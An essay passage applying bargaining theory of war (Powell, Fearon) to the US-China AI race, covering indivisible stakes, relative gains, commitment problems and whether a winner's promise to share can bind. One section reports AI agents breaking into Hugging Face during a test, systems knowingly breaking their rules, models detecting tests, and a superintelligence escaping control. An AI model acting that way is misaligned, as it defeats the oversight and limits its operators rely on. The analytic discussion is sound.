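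The assumption of shared odds looks weaker for AI than for most disputes over territory. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites can find a rival's data centres but cannot show which algorithms run on them, and that this problem will get worse as developers keep their best models to themselves. According to the essay, well-placed spies would supply much of the missing information. The essay sets indivisibility aside in a footnote, partly because rivals could draw lots, and treats private information and commitment problems as the real dangers. That emphasis is right if Powell is correct. But a lottery between two AI powers would need odds that both accept, and neither can easily check the other's claims about its chances.

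### Whether a prize won by lot is worth as much

Powell's comparison also assumes that the prize is the same whichever way a state wins it. In several situations it is not.

Some people enjoy a fight, or feel bound to have one. Fearon noted that war is wasteful only if states do not enjoy fighting "for its own sake", and thought no more needed saying. Jackson and Morelli go a little further and describe leaders who believe they are acting on divine orders, and so do not see themselves as choosing at all. No bargain will appeal to such a leader, even one that others could enforce perfectly. They also consider wars of pure revenge, such as the Trojan War as the *Iliad* tells it, but think these are rare. They think most wars that people call religious had other causes as well. The Crusaders, for example, divided the land they won into petty principalities and went on fighting one another in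 Europe.

More often, people would accept the prize but object to the way of deciding who gets it. A government might think it shameful to toss a coin for a province where its citizens live, and a believer might think the same about a shrine. Suppose winning by lot is worth only a fraction v of what winning by force would be worth without the damage. The draw is then worth pv to A, and the war p(1 − d), so A prefers the draw only if v is greater than 1 − d. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and the indignity of the draw takes away 30 per cent of its value, each of two evenly matched sides gets 0.35 from the draw and 0.4 from the war, and both would rather fight. They would prefer the draw if war destroyed more than 30 per cent of the prize. Unlike the others, this objection applies only to indivisible stakes, since two states that refuse to gamble over a divisible good can divide it.

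Winning a war may also remove the rival, as it does in Powell's basic model. After a draw the loser still has its army, and both sides may have to keep paying for defence. Suppose this costs each of them 0.15. The draw is then worth 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 to each, again less than the 0.4 from a war that leaves the winner with nobody to guard against. Powell analyses this problem in the same article, though not in connection with lotteries. He finds that a state may attack if deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to get rid of it. He reasonably treats this as another commitment problem. If both sides could promise to disarm after the draw, they would save the 0.15 and prefer the draw again, but they cannot rely on each other to disarm.

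Fearon attributed most apparent indivisibility to domestic politics. A leader whose voters would never forgive a coin toss has a reason to refuse one even if the rival would honor the result. Powell's proof leaves out this reason because it treats each state as a single actor. Elsewhere in the article, he does show that a similar difficulty can come from a commitment problem within a state. A faction in power may go to war because settling would make it more likely to lose office. Peace leaves more to share, so its domestic opponents would gain by promising to look after it if it settled, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once in office. This argument probably does not cover voters who are simply outraged. Their case seems to fit better under conflicts of interest between leaders and populations, which Jackson and Morelli list as a separate cause of war.

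### Whether the reduction is only a new label

A sceptic could object that Powell has merely moved one cause of war into a broader category, a danger he saw himself. He wrote that if different wars have in common only that states could not bind themselves, then "commitment problem" is largely serving as a "catch-all label". He thought the term would be useful only if a few general mechanisms explained many cases.

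Powell's later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, sharpens the worry by defining commitment problems broadly. One exists whenever every equilibrium of a game is worse for all the players than some other outcome. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing alone.) The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, as does nearly any situation in which well-informed, rational parties are certain to reach a wasteful outcome. War over an indivisible stake therefore qualifies almost automatically, once one notices that both sides would do better to draw lots for the stake than to fight. Powell himself says that commitment problems are easy to find and that the harder task is describing the mechanisms that produce them. He is also more tentative about indivisibility than he was in 2006, writing that it is "probably best seen"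 as a kind of commitment problem, and he calls the wider preference for commitment over information a research "bet".

Judged by his own standard, the 2006 article explains some commitment problems better than others. It shows that a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift of power, underlies preventive wars, first-strike wars and wars over strategically valuable ground. It gives indivisible stakes a separate argument, which they need because no such shift occurs. When A wins the draw, B's army is as strong as before, but B's reward for keeping the peace has fallen from an even chance of the territory to nothing.

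Another case outside the main mechanism suggests that the reduction is nonetheless more than a matter of words. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) study wars that take time and in which each side holds part of the good until the end. The Tamil Tigers, for example, governed territory for more than two decades, with a capital, courts and a bank, before they lost their war against the government of Sri Lanka. Suppose B is an impatient rebel group of this kind and A is a patient government. The government puts 80 per cent of its weight on what happens after the war, and the rebels put 20 per cent. During the war the rebels hold nine tenths of the good. The government has a 90 per cent chance of taking everything at the end, and each side loses 0.1 in every period of fighting.

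War is then worth 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the government, and 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66 to the rebels. No permanent split of the good can give the two sides a combined 1.38, even though the good is perfectly divisible.

Powell's method can be used to find the missing deal, in which the two sides copy what the war would have done without fighting. The rebels keep nine tenths for as long as the war would have lasted, and then nine tenths go to the government. This is worth 0.74 to each side. But when the transfer is due, the rebels would rather fight to keep what they hold, and the government, foreseeing this, never agrees to the deal. Spaniel and colleagues call this a distinct kind of commitment problem, in which power never shifts. They compare it to an indivisible stake, where a weighted coin toss would work if the parties could trust it.

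So the label "commitment problem" covers several mechanisms, and anyone who uses it still has to say which one is at work. Reducing indivisibility to a commitment problem provides a procedure, which is to take the contest that the parties expect, remove the waste, and ask why they could not hold each other to the result. Jackson and Morelli, who thank Powell for comments, do not adopt this approach. They still list indivisibility separately from failures of commitment, because some mutually beneficial agreements are not feasible when resources cannot be split. This is a fair description of what negotiators face, but as theory it leaves out the possibility of awarding the whole stake by a draw.

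### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Relative standing is the hardest case for Powell's argument. Everything so far assumes that each side cares only about what it ends up with, but governments in a race often care a good deal about how the other side does.

Wanting to be first does not in itself make a bargain difficult. Two cities that each want the tallest tower can draw lots for the title, and both do better than if they ruin themselves building. A bargain becomes difficult if each city is pleased when the other wastes money. Similarly, a state that counts its rival's losses as its own gains will not regard all of a war's destruction as a loss.

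To see how much this matters, let each side subtract from its own payoff w times the payoff of its rival. If w is 0, it ignores the rival. If w is 1, it cares only about the gap between them. It is convenient to go back to separate costs of war, cA and cB. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x (or a chance x of the whole, which comes to the same thing on average) and B the rest. For A,

- the settlement is worth x − w(1 − x), which is (1 + w)x − w;
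- war is worth (p − cA) − w(1 − p − cB), which is (1 + w)p − w − cA + w × cB.

A prefers the settlement if the first is greater than the second, which is to say if

x > p − (cA − w × cB)/(1 + w).

The same steps for B, whose settlement is worth (1 − x) − wx and whose war is worth (1 − p − cB) − w(p − cA), give

x < p + (cB − w × cA)/(1 + w).

The width of the bargaining range is the distance between these two limits. Adding the fractions gives (cA + cB − w × cA − w × cB)/(1 + w), or

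(1 − w)(cA + cB)/(1 + w).

When w is 0, this is cA + cB, as in Fearon's model. Suppose war costs each side 0.1. The range is then 0.2 wide if neither side minds how the other does (w = 0), and about 0.07 wide (0.5 × 0.2 / 1.5) if w is 0.5. If w is 1, the width is zero, however destructive the war. A lottery does not help in that case, because with equal costs, a lottery with the same odds as the war is worth exactly as much to each side as the war itself.

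A range of 0.07 still allows a settlement, but it leaves little room for mistakes. With w at 0.5, a settlement becomes impossible if each side overrates its own chances by three and a half percentage points, whereas with w at 0 each side can overrate them by nearly ten points and still find one. Rivalry of this kind may therefore do most of its harm by allowing ordinary misjudgements to prevent a settlement.

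It also rules out Powell's particular draw before it is strong enough to overturn his conclusion. Suppose w is 0.5 and war would cost A only 0.02 but B 0.1. A insists on a chance of more than p + 0.02, because it would enjoy B's heavier losses, and B will concede anything up to p + 0.06. A would therefore reject a draw that matches the odds of the war, but both sides would accept one tilted slightly in A's favour.

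In the 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists debated whether states think this way. Structural realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states with no authority above them, held that states worry mostly about relative gains and so find it hard to cooperate. Neoliberal institutionalists, who think international institutions can sustain cooperation, assumed that states worry mostly about their own absolute gains. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that the distinction obscures more than it reveals, because any division of a fixed good is already relative. If China keeps what it holds in a dispute with India, India has less than it wanted. The algebra partly supports this argument. Whatever the value of w, A prefers a larger x to a smaller one, so a taste for relative gains does not change how A ranks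 peaceful divisions. The distinction still matters because a taste for relative gains changes how A weighs those divisions against a war that hurts both sides.

The source of w matters as much as its size. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objected to simply assuming that states prefer either absolute or relative gains, and traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face. On this view, a government may begrudge its rival's gains because the rival could later turn them into military power. Then w measures fear, which a binding promise not to exploit the gains would reduce, so the hard case becomes a commitment problem again. But if a government wants its rival to be worse off for the satisfaction of it, or because it values prestige above everything else, no promise will help, and Powell's argument fails when w reaches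 1.

Few governments are likely to be that spiteful. A state with w equal to 1 would feel no worse off after losing half its economy, so long as its rival lost as much. Values between 0 and 1 are more plausible, and for those some bargain is always possible.

More competitors also help. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more of them. A small extension of the model suggests why. Suppose A and B each compare themselves with the average of their two rivals, one of which is a bystander, C. Each then puts only half its weight on the other, so a w of 1 works like a w of 0.5, and the range widens from zero to 0.07. A war that damages A and B equally leaves both further behind C. This helps only a little in an AI race that both leading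 governments see as a contest between the United States and China, but it does give them a reason to take other countries into account.

### The premises that matter

The reduction requires that the two sides roughly agree on their chances of winning and that they see the destruction as a net loss. It does not require a divisible good, cautious leaders or an especially costly war. If either premise fails, war may follow, but indivisibility is not the cause, because the same failure would prevent a deal over money. Indivisible stakes require one further premise, that people will accept a chance of getting the whole good in place of a share. If they will neither divide the good nor gamble for it, and nothing else can compensate them, the stake is indivisible in a sense that Powell's argument does not reduce to a commitment problem. Whether this is true of the prize in an AI race depends on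 what the prize consists of.

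## What the prize in an AI race consists of

The prize in an AI race has at least five parts: the economic output that AGI would make possible, military advantage, security from domination by others, authority over rules and long-run resources, and the standing of having been first. People who call the race winner-take-all usually speak of these as a single thing. They can accept that governments could easily split some parts, such as money, and still believe that the winner would get all of them, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could take the rest by force.

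### How a small lead could become permanent

The argument starts from the claim that a lead of only a few months could decide the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the usual conclusion, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

Months could matter that much if progress sped up. Suppose two projects improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If AI speeds up research until capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, because six months now contain six doublings. The lead is still six months, but each month covers more progress. If the leader's better AI also lets it do research faster than the follower, its lead in time grows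 as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely unless the world agrees to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary rate.

A lead in AI gives power over rivals only if the AI can do something to them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists four powers that advocates have claimed for AGI: military and cyber force that other states could not resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and control of information that could reshape an enemy's politics. A state with irresistible force could shut down its rivals' AI programmes, leaving nobody to catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this outcome in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which later modellers cite when they assume that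 the loser gets nothing.

The leader need not be malicious, since fear of being overtaken would be motive enough. But the argument holds only if the leader stays ahead long enough to build the weapons its AI designs, those weapons work against nuclear powers, and the leader is willing to use them before its rivals catch up.

### What the models assume about the loser

Formal models of the race represent the winner-take-all belief by the payoff to the side that comes second. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that payoff is about zero. Two states decide when to deploy an AGI worth V, which is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. If it is not, each state suffers damage D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader also pays an investment cost I.

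- Leading is worth (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Following is worth SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, a disaster would do 100 in damage to each state, the investment costs 8, and the follower gains nothing. Each state then prefers leading to following if the AGI is worth more than 10, but prefers deploying it to having no AGI only if it is worth more than 35. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a value of 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower expects to lose 20, so each wants to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. A more dangerous technology widens the region. Doubling the damage to 200 raises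 the upper limit from 35 to 60 and leaves the lower limit at 10.

Giving the loser a share of the prize shrinks the region. If the loser gets a quarter, the region runs from 20 to about 47. If it gets five twelfths (about 42 per cent), the region's limits meet at 60 and it disappears. An AGI worth 60 is also just valuable enough to justify the risk to both states together. The share needed to eliminate the region rises with the damage but never reaches a half. At a half, no prize is large enough for a state to want to go first, because the follower gets as much as the leader without paying for the investment.

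In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that the loser also gets something. The first country to develop AGI receives A, and the other receives B, which is more than zero because the loser can still adopt the technology. Each country chooses between ordinary and accelerated development. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than a half.

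A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual caution. If c is larger, mutual caution is stable once each country expects it, and the difficulty is coordinating on it. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 12. If the loser gets 10, accelerating gains 0.2 × 90 = 18, which is more than 12, so both countries accelerate. If the loser gets 50, accelerating gains only 10, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual caution. The gain equals c when the loser gets 40.

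Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does the countries earn income from lesser AI. In the example where the loser gets 10, accelerating brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. Suppose each country must stick to one policy throughout, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Both countries then stay cautious if mutual caution earns over 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance of arrival is 50 per cent, mutual caution has to earn over 6 more per round. Mutual caution may therefore hold while AGI seems distant but break down as it gets closer.

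*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In Root's model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. This holds even without decisive "wonder weapons". Adding them makes the competition worse, as do repeated play and the option of striking first. Only the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. If Root is right, two states may attack each other's progress even when the loser of the race would keep a lot.

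These models also differ in what happens when a state holds back. In *Strategic Preemption*, its rival deploys instead. In Abraham and colleagues' model, somebody still develops AGI, but more carefully. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two states that hold back can prevent AGI from being built at all. The essay finds that how bad it is to lose to a rival has no effect on whether a mutual pause can be stable, because a state that builds while its rival pauses cannot lose to that rival. If winning is worth 1, losing control of the AI is worth −9 and a pause is worth 0, then breaking the pause has a positive expected value only if the risk of losing control is below 10 per cent.

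The loser's payoff matters again as soon as a state doubts its rival, because the worse it is to lose, the less suspicion it takes to end a pause. Suppose the risk of losing control is 20 per cent, so that both states would keep a pause they trusted, and that each would have an even chance of winning a race. If losing to the rival is worth −1, a state should build when it thinks its rival is more than 56 per cent likely to build. If losing is worth −3, that threshold falls to 38 per cent.

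### What a nuclear-armed loser would keep

Whether the loser's payoff is close to zero depends largely on whether AGI could overcome nuclear weapons. A Lowy Institute article, *Nuclear fallacy*, assumes that it could, and describes the leader's period of dominance as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". Fearon disagrees in his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. He points out that nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. If the American economy cannot overcome that danger at its present size, it probably could not do so even if AGI made it several times larger.

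A state could escape this mutual vulnerability only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose the target has 200 separately based weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker would destroy all 200 only 13 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it would succeed 82 per cent of the time, which still leaves almost one chance in five of retaliation. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligent planner would struggle to estimate how likely it was to work.

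The chances might not be independent, since a cyberattack on the enemy's command system could disable every weapon at once. Fearon answers that states already largely isolate these systems from outside networks and could isolate them more strictly. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons themselves. The defender can also add decoys, move its forces according to coin tosses that no AI could predict, or hide weapons in the attacker's own country. Hiding weapons there would work even against a perfect missile shield. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

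Rendall and colleagues question whether such limits can be set on a superintelligence. They think that Fearon discounts the threat because it is hard to conceive of, and reply that this does not make it improbable. They cite a comparison with gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to some imagined powers, such as the ability to brainwash a country's generals. He argues that if AGI could have any power that physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that AGI could never have such powers.

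If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed loser keeps its territory and its government. He compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The loser of an AI race could still outbid the winner over whatever it cared about most. It might have to give way over marginal territory, and Fearon concedes that a one-sided advantage in cyberwarfare could greatly help conventional attacks for a time. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would have much less protection. The assumption that the loser gets nothing is therefore more plausible for most of the world than for the United States and China, the two countries the models are usually meant to describe.

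### Catching up, stealing and aiming at something else

The leader also has to stay ahead while it turns its AI into power. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires factories and thousands of decisions by people whose interests conflict. Rivals can copy the design in the meantime. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, stealing what it can and trying to put the technology to better use. Similarly, CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

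Theft would limit the leader's advantage without necessarily ending it. A state that stole a finished model would have the same AI as the leader, but it could run fewer copies if it had fewer advanced chips. The stolen model would also soon be out of date if the leader was improving its AI quickly. Theft helps most if progress is slow or the thief can steal repeatedly.

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. The true gap may differ because leading laboratories do not release their most capable models. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, the United States leads in large models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), while China leads in physical AI such as robots. American companies are also spending far more on AI than most rivals could. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft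 have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

Chinese laboratories have responded partly by getting more from each chip. In written testimony to Congress, Chan described how DeepSeek reduced the computing and memory its models need, and how Z.ai, another Chinese company, adopted the same design. This shows that a good idea can spread between companies within China, but not that they could keep up with an American laboratory that kept its methods secret and whose AI was rapidly improving itself. A gap of some months is the kind of lead that Aschenbrenner warned about, and its importance depends on how much progress the leader makes in that time.

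China may not be racing for AGI. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. American Affairs similarly calls the view of AI as something like electricity perhaps the most influential one in China. It also describes a rival school that hopes to reach AGI through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. CNAS says AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

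This evidence is fairly consistent, but the analysts are not all independent, since Chan also appears on the Brookings podcast. Chinese companies may also want something different from the government. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A rival also cannot tell from a government's present aims what that government will want in five years. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the winner takes everything, they would have a strong reason to start racing.

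For now, the difference in aims could make the prize easier to divide. Suppose the United States values being first to AGI at 70 and leading in industrial uses of AI at 30, while China values them the other way round. If each takes the part it values more, each gets 70, which is better than an even chance of getting everything. This works only if being first to AGI does not also let the United States take the industrial lead later.

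### When no state wins

Everything so far assumes that whoever builds the AI controls it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence might escape human control and impose its own order on every state. They point out that some current systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them, and cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested, which makes their later behavior harder to predict. This evidence doesn't prove that a superintelligence would escape, and Rendall and colleagues consider the risk uncertain. But the possibility that both states lose lowers the value of reaching AGI, and a race makes that outcome more likely if speed comes at the expense of safety.

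Roussel and colleagues calculate how much this might change a state's choice. In their model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. If the AI escapes control, each state gets −C. Each state can race, which brings a 15 per cent chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its AI safe, which removes that danger but slows the state down.

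Suppose the two states are evenly matched, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about the capability needed to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). If C is 1, this comes to 0.57 and the state should race. If C is 2, it comes to 0.45 and the state should pause. Racing and pausing are worth the same when C is about 1.6. If C is above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival is racing. Between these two values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and race otherwise.

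A pause is easier to keep when the winner's advantage is smaller. With W at 0.7, the lower turning point falls from 1.6 to 0.8. With W below about 0.39, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause, even if a disaster is no worse for it than getting nothing (C = 0). A larger share for the loser and a greater fear of disaster therefore both favour restraint, and the more there is of one, the less states need of the other.

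A state that is behind has less reason to be careful. Suppose W is again 1 and the leader would win nine times in ten if both states followed the same policy. If C is 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the follower should race, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. A leader that considered only its own incentives would overlook the follower's reason to race.

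In *Strategic Preemption*, by contrast, where waiting does not avert the disaster, fear can even speed up the race if each side thinks the other is more careless. In the earlier example, suppose a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. It would then lose 28 on average by deploying a worthless AGI and 30 by letting its rival go first, so it would rather deploy the worthless AGI than wait. The risk of disaster restrains a state only if the state believes that holding back will lower the risk.

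Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent risk from surveys of experts, whose answers vary widely. With a 5 per cent risk, the lower turning point rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. They argue that governments and the public now think losing control would be worse than they used to, but most of their evidence concerns Western countries and comes from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about Beijing, or about Washington in late 2026. Their moratorium also leaves the prize undivided. If both states pause, one still wins in the end, and if W is 1 the other gets nothing. The fear of losing control gives rivals a reason to slow down, but they would still have to agree on what each gets once the AI is safe.

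### Which parts can be divided

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence. These would probably come at different times and in different amounts, so it makes sense to ask how rivals could divide each one.

Economic output is divisible. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and governments already know how to split money. Some of the output can be shared without being divided. If an AI designs a new drug, for example, both countries can use the design. Two users cannot make full use of the same AI chip at the same time, but the owners of the chips can divide them by number or by the hour. The difficulty is that a government can spend its share on weapons, which Powell saw as the reason for the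 concern about relative gains.

Military advantage is positional, so two states cannot both be ahead, even if both have better drones. They can still bargain over how large the lead should be, or agree to have none. Such a bargain is easiest if a slightly larger lead brings only slightly more power. It is much harder if, at some point, the leader could suddenly disarm its rival, because each side would then fear letting the other get close to that point. Fearon's argument implies that no such point exists between well-prepared nuclear powers, though he expects states to pay for new and possibly dangerous countermeasures to make sure of it.

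Security from domination is not a rival good, since one country's freedom from conquest does not reduce another's. The United States and China both have it now and can both keep it, which makes it divisible between them, as long as nuclear deterrence survives AGI. For a state that has no nuclear deterrent, or whose deterrent AGI could defeat, it is divisible only in principle. The winner would give up little by leaving such a state in peace, but the state's safety would depend on the winner continuing to choose to do so. A state that had been disarmed might also never recover its independence.

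Authority over rules and long-run resources is also divisible only in principle. Countries can follow different rules on many subjects. Some rules, such as those on who may build a superintelligence, may have to be the same everywhere, but states can share the power to make them through votes and vetoes. Resources can be physically split, including those of outer space if superintelligence makes them available. A reader commenting on the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that such a prize might be so large that winning it would be as good as losing control would be bad. In the essay's model, a state that thought so would break a pause even if the risk of disaster was nearly 50 per cent.

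But most governments would probably find the second half of such a vast prize less useful than the first. If the value of a share rises with its square root, half the resources are worth 71 per cent as much as all of them, so two rivals would both much prefer an equal split to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. A government that wanted to shape the whole future according to its own values would see less benefit in sharing. And any division would have to last a very long time, during which a state with a decisive strategic advantage could change the terms.

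The prestige of being first is positional. Drexel notes in *Promethean Rivalry* that nuclear weapons and space exploration mattered to national prestige in the Cold War well beyond their direct contribution to economic or military power. Rivals cannot take turns at having been first, as they could at having the tallest tower, because the order of past events does not change. But a contest may have several firsts. In the space race, the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, and the United States landed the first people on the Moon. AGI may also have several firsts, especially since CNAS expects that its arrival might be neither a single event nor observable by outsiders. Two governments could each claim a different milestone, or build a system together and announce it on the same day.

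## Why a winner's promise to share may not bind

In principle, rivals in an AI race could divide most of the prize, but the division also has to last. If the state that builds AGI first becomes much stronger than its rival, it can take back whatever it agreed to give up, and the rival knows this before signing. Two states could therefore fight even if the prize were only money, which is easy to divide.

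Ordinary wars involve a milder form of the same problem. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of Ukraine, which on one view should be willing to give up some territory for a ceasefire. But without security guarantees, nothing would stop Russia from annexing a little more a few years later, so a concession that looks better than war today may be only the first of several.

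### What the rising side can credibly offer

Powell describes two sides that divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure an expected share permanently, but force destroys some of the benefits. The share each side could secure this way changes over time. Powell found the same structure in models of wars between states, civil wars, coups and bureaucratic policy.

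Let the stream be worth 1 in each period. Both sides value the future less than the present, so they multiply a benefit that comes one period later by a discount factor, δ, which is below 1. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Powell calls this total B (no longer the name of a player). Side 1 is the leader, whose power is about to grow, and side 2 is the follower. M1(t) and M2(t) are what the leader and the follower could each secure by fighting in period t.

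To keep the follower from fighting today, the leader must offer it at least M2(t). The leader can hand over the whole of today's flow, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of the future. But from the next period on it could secure M1(t + 1) by force, so nobody will believe that it would settle for less. That leaves at most B − M1(t + 1) for the follower, who discounts this amount because it comes a period later. The most that the leader can credibly offer is therefore

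1 + δ[B − M1(t + 1)].

If M2(t) is greater than this, the follower fights, even though both sides know everything about each other and can divide the stream as finely as they like.

For example, let the sides be evenly matched today, and let a war destroy a fifth of the stream. Each could secure 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 by fighting. A permanent equal split would give each of them 5, so both have good reason to want a deal. Now suppose that AGI will raise the leader's chance of winning to 80 per cent in the next period. The leader could then secure 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4, so it can credibly offer 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 6.4) = 4.24. The follower does slightly better by accepting this than by fighting for 4. With larger shifts it does not:

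| The leader's position after the shift | What it could secure by force | Most it can credibly offer | The follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 80% of the time | 6.4 | 4.24 | Accepts |
| Wins 95% of the time | 7.6 | 3.16 | Fights |
| Always wins, but war destroys a fifth | 8 | 2.8 | Fights |
| Takes everything at no cost | 10 | 1 | Fights |

The turning point is a chance of about 83 per cent. Powell also expresses the condition as a comparison. The follower fights if

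δM1(t + 1) − M1(t) > B − [M1(t) + M2(t)].

The left side measures the growth in the leader's power, and the right side is what the two would save by avoiding war, which in the example is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. A rise to 80 per cent gives a growth of 1.76, which is less than the saving, and a rise to 95 per cent gives 2.84, which is more.

The leader is also worse off because of this. It can expect 4 if the follower attacks, but would have received 5 from an equal split that both could trust. It would therefore benefit from being unable to break its promise. The only part of its offer that does not depend on that promise is the 1 it can transfer today, before its power grows.

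### Fast shifts and slow ones

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the leader's odds again rise from 50 to 95 per cent, but in three equal steps, the leader can hand over the whole stream for three periods, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 to the follower. After that, the follower can keep 24 per cent of the stream, because the leader could secure only 76 per cent by force. This adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 2.4 = 1.75, for a total of 4.46. The follower accepts, and the leader would rather wait than fight at worse odds. With two steps, the total is only 3.84 and the follower fights. If a period is a year, an AGI that took three years to change the balance of power would allow a deal, while one that took a year or two would not.

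Some of the things rivals might divide are themselves sources of power, so giving up a share weakens the giver in the next round of bargaining. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced AI chips would be another. Yet in a 1996 model by Fearon, which Powell describes, the states never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The weaker state gives way a little at a time because at no step would it do better by fighting.

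War can break out in this model if one side's chance of winning jumps, as it might when a state gains control of a mountain pass. Powell finds that if war destroys a share d of the good, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when d is 0.2. Gradual progress in AI may therefore leave the weaker side worse off without ever giving it a good moment to resist. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) considers a similar case, in which the United States might increase its computing power and the size of its training runs so steadily that no single step prompted China to intervene.

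### How a divisible prize comes to look indivisible

A leader that can take everything at no loss to itself has no material reason to leave the follower a share, so it will not keep an agreement to do so. An agreement is self-enforcing if each side prefers to keep it at every stage without an outside enforcer. Once one side has such a lead, the only self-enforcing division gives that side everything. While the race is still open, either side might become that leader. Only two outcomes would last, all to one side or all to the other, so the rivals face what looks like an indivisible stake, even if they could divide the prize itself.

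Powell argued that when a stake is indivisible, the underlying obstacle to agreement is a commitment problem. His condition also implies, though he does not say so, that a commitment problem makes the divisible stake in an AI race look indivisible. People who call the race winner-take-all may therefore be right that the winner would keep everything but wrong to attribute this to an indivisible prize. No method of dividing the prize helps unless something also constrains the winner.

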